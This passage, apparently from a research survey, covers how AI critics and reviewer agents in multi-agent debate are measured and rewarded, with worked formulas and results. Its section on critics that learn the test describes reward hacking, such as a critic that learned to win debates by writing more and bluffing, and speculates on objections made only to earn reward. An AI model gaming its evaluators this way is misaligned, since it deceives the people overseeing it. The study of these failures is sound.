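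Good criticism can score badly on these measures. Suppose three agents review the payment change, and the one that found the double charge receives 10 of the 12 units of influence. The asymmetry is 0.48, which is worse than the ideal score of 0 that the agents would get if they had swayed each other equally. Yet the maintainer would want the agent with the evidence to dominate. Pitre and colleagues designed the measure for discussions such as city planning, where each participant should have an equal say. Responsiveness has a similar problem, because an agent that abandons a valid objection to join the majority also moves towards the group, and only the rating of its reasoning can show whether it was persuaded or just gave in.

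### Counts, tone, wording and agreement

The number of objections carries some information. Nguyen and colleagues had AI systems review pairs of conference papers, one well received and one poorly received. The best system made more comments on the poorly received paper in 83% of pairs. But the count doesn't show whether any comment is correct, and it can't be compared across critics. In the same reviewing system, GPT-5.5 averaged about 16 comments on well-received papers, while Grok-4.1-Fast averaged about 7 on poorly received ones, so comparing their totals could suggest that the well-received papers were worse.

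Tone is an even poorer guide, since hostile instructions made Qian's agents sound far more critical while their answers stayed almost the same.

Similar wording can make two different objections look equivalent. For example, "The retry charges the card twice if the bank's reply is lost" and "The retry charges the card twice if the customer clicks again" share most of their words but describe different bugs. Byun and colleagues demonstrated the problem by replacing the initial cause in a biological explanation, leaving the rest unchanged, and testing whether three methods detected the change. A standard measure of word overlap never did. A method based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, detected it in 8% of cases, and a model acting as a judge detected it in 83%.

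The judge's detection rate depended heavily on its instructions. It detected 38% of the replaced causes with no criteria and 96% when told to compare each part of the explanation separately. Even with the usual criteria, it detected only 13% of the replaced middle steps. The same judge decided whether hypotheses differed in the removal test, so that test may have missed changes of this kind.

Critics can agree because they share habits, so their agreement doesn't necessarily corroborate a claim. In the NeurIPS reviews, two committees worked separately, and about a third of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee. Liu and colleagues found that claims made by both committees were upheld and refuted at rates within 0.8 percentage points of those for claims made by only one.

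### How well model judges agree with people

Most of these tests rely on a model to decide whether an objection matches a known flaw, has support in the source or received an answer. Researchers often compare such a judge with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

*ProReviewer* (2026) used a small model to judge whether reviews had identified logical errors planted in research papers. The model's kappa with human annotators was 0.73. If two raters each say "yes" half the time, they agree on 50% of items by chance, and a kappa of 0.73 corresponds to agreement on about 87%. When the model credited a review with finding an error, it was right 88% of the time. In the other cases, the review commented on the same subject as the error but didn't identify it. A model judge like this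 would therefore tend to overrate vague critics whose objections are close to the flaw.

Agreement can be much lower on broad questions of quality. Pitre and colleagues showed people pairs of debates and asked which had the better deliberation. A model judge picked the same debate as people did in 56–63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The average of the researchers' process measures matched people's choices in 70–75% of pairs. But the researchers had asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are close to what the measures calculate. These percentages are also uncertain by more than ten points either way, because there were 60 pairs from each subject.

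Agreement among model judges is easier to obtain and is weaker evidence. The three judges that Zubeldia and colleagues used to match comments with planted errors were unanimous in 93.5% of cases, but people checked their decisions for only one paper. Byun and colleagues found 96–98% agreement between three judge models about whether hypotheses were the same, but acknowledge that the models may share biases. In the experiment by Marro and colleagues, replacing people with even GPT-3.5 for the final decisions left the ranking of answering models unchanged, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because people had decided only 61 claims in the main experiment.

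### Critics that learn the test

A critic can learn to satisfy any fixed measure, especially if developers train it on that measure. Google DeepMind's critic, for example, learned to win debates by writing more. Training could exploit a similar weakness in each test in this section. A critic could learn to recognise the small, clean edits typical of planted bugs. If developers rewarded it for upheld witnesses, it could report only the easiest flaws and ignore a subtle but serious one. If they rewarded concessions, it could make small demands that the coding agent would lose nothing by accepting. If they rewarded changed outcomes, it could demand conspicuous changes to sound code. Agents rewarded for engagement could start with extreme positions so that they could moderate them later.

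New test material makes some of this harder. Litvak published the planted errors knowing this would end their use as a test, and reasoned that anyone could repeat the exercise with ten new papers. New errors help only if they also vary in kind, because a critic that has learned how one model plants errors will recognise that model's next batch.

It also helps to check a critic with a different test from the one used to train it. The shop could train its critic to produce witnesses, then test it by hiding 50 old bugs among sound changes and counting how many it reports. A critic that had learned to raise only easy objections would still have nearly all its witnesses upheld, but it would miss most of the difficult bugs.

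## Designs that make dissent carry information

If the online shop finds that its critic objects to sound and flawed changes alike, it can adjust what the critic sees, what counts as an answer to an objection, or what the critic gains by being right. Adversarial Review, Qiu and Gill's code-review protocol, is a useful first case because they ran the same agents under two sets of rules.

### One reviewer and one critic

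In each cycle, a main agent writes code and leaves it unchanged while a reviewer and a critic discuss it. The reviewer lists the bugs it sees. The critic considers whether each one is real and whether the reviewer missed any, then ends with "agree" or "disagree". The reviewer responds, and they continue until they agree or reach five rounds. The main agent then edits the code and a new cycle begins. If the reviewer finds no flaw and the critic agrees at once, the code is accepted.

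Qiu and Gill first tried this on 105 competitive-programming tasks, with every agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest competing method was MARS, in which three reviewers work without seeing each other's comments and a separate agent combines their reviews.

| Method | Agents | Tasks solved | Hard tasks solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-critique | 1 | 77% | 35 |
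| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

The lead over MARS is about five tasks, which could be chance. One passage in the paper lists MARS at 85% and 43 hard tasks, but the five-point lead that Qiu and Gill report fits only the 82% figure.

The protocol did worse when the agents had to review 100 real pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub. GPT-5.2 compared their comments with those of the human reviewers. The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the agents' comments that match a human comment, with recall R, the share of human comments that the agents also made:

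F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose a human reviewer makes four comments and an agent makes five, two of which match the human's. The agent's precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.44. If the agent adds three speculative comments that match nothing, its precision falls to 0.25 and its F1 to 0.33.

Adversarial Review scored 0.457, lower than a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewers (0.503), so the critic apparently made the reviews worse. Qiu and Gill examined two bad cases. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns, and the critic endorsed them all and added a speculative bug of its own. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the critic gave up a real concern after a confident reply, and the review scored 0.286. MARS caught the same bug and scored 0.667.

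Qiu and Gill attributed both failures to pressure to agree, and rewrote the prompts. The critic now has to choose one of three verdicts:

- agree, if every reported bug is real and the critic has nothing to add
- disagree with evidence, citing code that contradicts a reported bug
- disagree with a concern, if it has a doubt but no code to cite

If the critic agrees, the reviewer keeps its comments as they are. If the critic cites code, the reviewer revises or drops the comment. If the critic states a concern, the reviewer must settle it by citing code that confirms or refutes the bug, so a confident tone is no longer enough. With the same agents in the same arrangement, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of any method tested.

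That figure is probably too high. Qiu and Gill found the failures among the 100 pull requests, changed the prompts to deal with them, and scored the new prompts on the same 100. They report no test on new pull requests, and they did not revise the rival methods' prompts in this way. The 0.03 lead over two independent reviewers might not hold on new code. F1 also counts a valid comment as an error if no human reviewer made it.

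Under the new rule, speculative comments can still accumulate when neither agent challenges them. The reviewer doesn't have to defend a hedged comment if the critic agrees with it, and the prompt tells the reviewer to include any bug the critic says it missed.

Qiu and Gill also tested the protocol on fixing 500 GitHub issues, this time with the original two verdicts. The protocol solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for an agent working alone. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the lone agent, and they did not test whether several independent attempts using the same total number of tokens would have done as well.

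Two of these issues show how the same loop can help or harm. In the plotting library matplotlib, clearing a chart made hidden labels reappear. The reviewer missed the cause, but the critic caught it, and the main agent removed the faulty reset instead of correcting its effects afterwards. Only this fix passed the tests. In the astronomy library astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called one function separately. Nobody had asked for that case to work, but the critic didn't object. The main agent rewrote stable code to handle it and failed the tests, while the lone agent's smaller change passed.

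### Answers recorded before discussion

The critic that dropped its concern had at least written it down first. If the shop saves the verdict each agent gives before reading the others', the maintainer can still see the double charge if the agent that found it later gives in. This takes almost no extra work, because most debate procedures already start with independent answers.

Independent answers can also go straight to a vote. Choi and colleagues proved that if agents are even slightly more likely to give the right answer than any other, the probability that a vote picks it approaches 1 as the number of independent agents grows. If each agent is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the vote is right about 68% of the time with five agents and about 85% with 25. But when a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding agents makes it more likely to win.

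Some discussion after the first answers may still help, but one exchange seems to be enough. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) followed ten teams of small models from different families. The teams averaged 84.6% before any discussion and 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level through three more exchanges.

A maintainer can't tell from a record of first answers which dissenter is right, so the record doesn't close Bertalanič and Fortuna's oracle gap. The record is most useful when the dissenter has attached something the maintainer can check.

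### Different information for each agent

Qian recommended giving agents different information, and Waites's *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a document-writing system that does so. A Composer drafts from source documents, and a Corroborator checks the draft against them. A Critic then judges whether the draft is clear and complete, but can't open the sources. The reasoning is that someone who knows the evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. The system never gives the Critic the function that retrieves the sources, so the separation doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

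In one project, two checkers, the Corroborator and the Critic, blocked different ways of evading a problem. The Composer had to write a literature review from search results that contained only titles, names and snippets. It invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. A later draft was an honest bibliography, which the Critic scored 28 out of 100 because it wasn't a review. In the next draft, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and that draft scored 85.

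Across 474 projects, the Corroborator checked 733 documents and found at least one unsupported claim in 52% of them. Tossing a coin would produce about the same split between passes and failures, so the split does not show real quality control, although Waites takes it as a sign of that. The Corroborator's hit and false-alarm rates are unknown because it was not tested on documents with known flaws. Scores rose by an average of 25 points over successive drafts, but the agent that awarded them also wrote some of the feedback. Waites ran no comparison without the separation, and the system drafted the paper about itself under human direction. The study is good evidence that separation is practical, at 29 cents per completed project, but weak evidence that it improves the result.

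*Refute-or-Promote* also restricts what critics read. One agent argues that a suspected security hole is real, and two others attack the claim without seeing that argument, so that the advocate can't steer them. Later, some attackers receive a full summary and others only the claim. In work on the encryption library wolfSSL, three agents read the same specification and made the same byte-order mistake. An agent that started fresh caught it, but it was also a stronger model. The procedure rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected holes, but nobody tested it without the restrictions.

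Giving critics more information doesn't always help much. Farrag gave code reviewers the results of running the examples printed in each task. Rejections of correct programs fell by 1.5 percentage points, and by only 0.4 points on the corrected labels, which could be chance. The programs were short, so the reviewers could probably work out many of those results by reading them. The shop's critic can't learn from the code how the bank behaves when its reply goes missing, so a test of that would give it new information.

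### Different models

In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, gave a mathematical reason to avoid teams of identical models. In their framework, a model first infers some interpretation θ of the question and then answers accordingly. When it also sees its peers' answers z₁ to zₙ, the weight it puts on an interpretation is proportional to

P(question | θ) · P(θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

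Each peer's answer is treated as separate evidence and multiplies the weight given to an interpretation. Suppose an answer is twice as likely under a misreading as under the right reading. One peer giving that answer doubles the relative weight of the misreading, and ten peers giving it multiply the weight by 1,024, even if all ten made the same mistake for the same reason. Estornell and Liu proved that as the number of identical agents grows, the probability that another round changes the favoured interpretation approaches zero. They also proved that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

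Their own experiments suggest that mixing models often doesn't help. They compared teams of six copies of one model with teams of three copies each of two models, using three pairings on four tasks. In ordinary debate, none of the 12 mixed results beat the better of the two single-model teams. On arithmetic, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88%, while three copies of GPT-3.5 with three of Mistral scored 56%. Adding a weaker model seems to have reduced accuracy more than the greater variety of mistakes improved it.

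These models are old, but Ferreira and colleagues found much the same with 80 teams, each of three different small models. Mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 43% for single-model teams, but their accuracy depended on how capable the members were, not on how much they differed. Similarly, Qian's committees rarely changed their opinions, however the models were mixed.

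Giving copies of one model different personas is cheaper than buying access to several models, but it can lower accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues tested teams with personas such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three tasks, compared with debate without personas. Very different personas did less harm but still gave no advantage.

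The evidence for mixing models is better when one model checks another's finished work. In the security campaign, a critic from a different model family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first family's agents had approved. It also found 3 bugs they had missed. These numbers are small, and the original model might have caught some of these problems on a second look.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

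Any design with several agents should be compared with spending the same money on independent answers and a vote. Ferreira and colleagues did this with 23 small models. They had three copies of each model debate for three rounds, producing nine answers, and compared the outcome with the most common of nine independent answers from the same model.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
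|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the last difference between debate and voting was statistically significant. Comparing the two by number of answers also makes debate look more efficient than it is, because its agents have to read one another's messages. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting and took 1.6 times as long. Teams of different models did slightly worse when they debated (88.4%) than when the same models voted independently (89.4%).

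An early version of the comparison put debate 1.8 points behind. The researchers then noticed that long transcripts were exceeding the models' input limits, and the deficit disappeared once they fixed this. Other studies that found debate inferior could contain the same error.

Debate can beat voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two GPT-4o agents debated for five rounds to infer facts that a product listing doesn't state, partly from its pictures. They did better than a vote on ten separate GPT-4o answers, especially for household goods, although the debate took longer. Both methods used ten calls, but they didn't use the same number of tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) summarises earlier work, including several studies in which self-correction or one long chain of reasoning matched or beat debate on an equal budget.

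These comparisons suit questions with short answers that a program can count. A simple majority vote doesn't work for lists of objections, because two reviewers may each find a different real bug. The nearest equivalent is to combine independent reviews, as MARS does. On pull requests, this approach scored about 0.03 below the revised version of Adversarial Review, but Qiu and Gill did not equalise the two methods' costs.

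### Discussion without forced agreement

Agents can also discuss a problem and then each act on their own conclusions. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, simulated drones responding to disasters on a ten-by-ten grid, where the severity of each disaster could change without warning. In one condition the drones discussed what to do, voted, and all followed the winning plan. In the other they held the same kind of discussion, but each drone chose its own action. When conditions changed often, the independent drones covered more than 95% of the areas that needed help in many trials, while those that followed the vote covered less than 65%.

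Judging by the logs, the voting teams probably did worse because they tended to send everyone to one zone and were slow to leave it, whereas an independent drone could investigate an unconfirmed report of a new fire. But the voting rule made every drone take the same action, which is a poor way to cover a map however well the team deliberates. A joint plan that sent drones to different places would have been a fairer comparison.

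The shop needs a single decision on whether to release the payment change, but it can let reviewers discuss the change and then file separate verdicts with their reasons instead of a joint statement. This removes one source of pressure on a lone dissenter. The shop could also add an honesty instruction like the one that reduced withholding in Mansuri and colleagues' hiring panels.

### Filtering objections before anyone answers them

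An objection can do harm just by reaching the agent that has to respond to it. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, studied agents that expanded short business drafts into formal reports. A draft might say that a project will cut processing time from 14 days to five. The agent would add that delivering the technology doesn't prove the project has met its objectives, although nobody had claimed it did.

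Chang first gave the writing agent a list of possible objections, each with the probability that a normal reader would raise it, and told it to ignore the unlikely ones. But an objection rated at 10% still ended up in the report. Chang then split the work among three agents. A reviewer lists objections, a filter selects those that readers are likely to raise, and a writer sees only the selected objections.

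| Method, over 25 drafts | Defensive claims | Unsupported facts | Claims kept from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | 59 | 2 | 80% |
| Told to avoid defensive writing | 7 | 51 | 78% |
| Reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 | 93% |

One model assessed all the reports, and a much simpler method did about as well. When Chang told the writer that it didn't need to consider doubts that weren't in the draft, the writer added one defensive claim and kept 96% of the draft's claims. But that instruction also blocks useful criticism, while the filter lets some through.

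The filter's standard, whether an ordinary reader would raise the objection, would be wrong for the shop. Few readers would think of a lost reply from the bank, so the objection about the double charge might never reach the coding agent.

For code, a filter can use tests instead. Jin and Chen designed one for reviewers that reject a program and propose a fix. It runs the program and the fix on the same tests and on newly generated inputs. If the fix behaves identically, or fails where the original works, the filter reverses the rejection. On one benchmark, with the filter, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 9% of correct programs, down from 46%, and accepted 3.1% of buggy ones, up from 1.9%.

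The newer reviewers in Farrag's replication made fewer false rejections even before filtering, and the filter reduced their false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. It worked equally well with only the examples printed in the task, so a developer without a hidden test suite could use it. It also reversed 11 correct rejections of buggy programs. Many of the remaining rejections that the benchmark counted as false were actually correct, because the programs had defects that its labels missed.

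### Credit for sound objections

A developer can give a critic the incentive that an assigned advocate lacks. Suppose the critic gains b when somebody upholds its objection, loses k when somebody refutes it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If it thinks the objection has a probability p of being right, objecting pays when

p·b > (1 − p)·k, that is, when p > k/(b + k)

If the critic gains b points for an upheld objection and loses k for a refuted one, it should object when it is more than 50% sure if b and k are equal. If k is three times b, the threshold rises to 75%. For payment code, where a missed bug is expensive, the shop might set b at nine times k, which lowers the threshold to 10%. Under any of these settings, the critic must be allowed to stay silent on sound work, or it will again be objecting to fill a quota.

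*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic in roughly this way, on the task of recognising sarcasm in pictures with text. The critic gives a draft answer a score s, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Part of its reward is s − 1 if the draft is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. Approving a right draft therefore earns 0, rejecting it costs 1, and rejecting a wrong draft earns 1. If p is the probability that the draft is wrong, the expected reward is

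p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(s − 1) = (1 − s)(2p − 1)

This is highest at s = 0 when p is above one half, so a critic that is 60% sure does best by reporting certainty. A developer who wants honest probabilities would need a different formula, such as one that penalises the squared error.

The critic also earns a reward for useful feedback. A fixed copy of the drafting agent revises its answer using the feedback, and the critic earns this reward only if the answer visibly improves. Objections made only for show then go unrewarded, but so do sound objections that the drafting agent is too weak to act on.

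*MADA-RL* (2026) compares the critic with the agents it criticises. The critic's accuracy signal is

2 · (R − a)

where R is 1 if its own answer is right and 0 otherwise, and a is the share of the other agents' answers that were right. A critic that is right when only a quarter of its peers are gets 1.5. If all of them are right and it agrees, it gets 0, and if it talks itself into a wrong answer it gets −2. Contradicting a sound consensus is therefore the most expensive thing it can do.

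All these schemes need a judge who knows which objections are right. If critics can fool the judge, the scheme rewards them for being persuasive, as happened when Google DeepMind's critic learned to bluff.

The agent receiving the criticism needs training too, or it may give up a right answer. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model according to what happened to its answer after criticism: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right one. The criticism could be hostile, neutral or supportive, so the model couldn't tell from the tone whether its answer was right. On three sets of science questions, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38% to 51% for a small Qwen model and from 45% to 56% for a larger one. Rewarding only the final answer did little to improve how the model handled criticism. But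 the criticism contained no evidence about the question, so the model learned to recheck its own work and may not have learned to weigh a specific objection.

### Permission to find nothing

A developer can let a reviewer raise no objections by changing the prompt, without any training. Qiu and Gill's prompt for pull requests includes the line "If the diff looks correct, say so." They didn't test the protocol without that line, so the line's effect is unknown, but it at least removes the assumption that something must be wrong.

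*Refute-or-Promote* instead instructs its attackers to destroy the claim in front of them. Two other rules limit the harm. Another agent argues the opposite case at the same time, and an attack succeeds only if it rests on the code, so an attacker that finds nothing there can't win by inventing a general complaint.

### Sound doubts that nobody can prove

The revised Adversarial Review rule can discard sound objections because the reviewer must settle every concern with code from the proposed change. For example, a reviewer may question whether the bank recognises a repeated payment request. That depends on the bank's system, so no code in the change can settle it, and the rule doesn't specify what happens then. The shop could list such concerns separately as unproved, each with the test that would settle it.

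The agents in *Refute-or-Promote* unanimously rejected a suspected overflow in lcms2, a library that handles colour in images, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. The human running the campaign overrode them. An agent with a different assignment, to search for other combinations of dimensions, then found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. The paper proposes automating the override by having a fresh agent argue for any finding that the others have unanimously rejected, but it doesn't test the idea. The campaign also didn't measure how many other real flaws its agents rejected.
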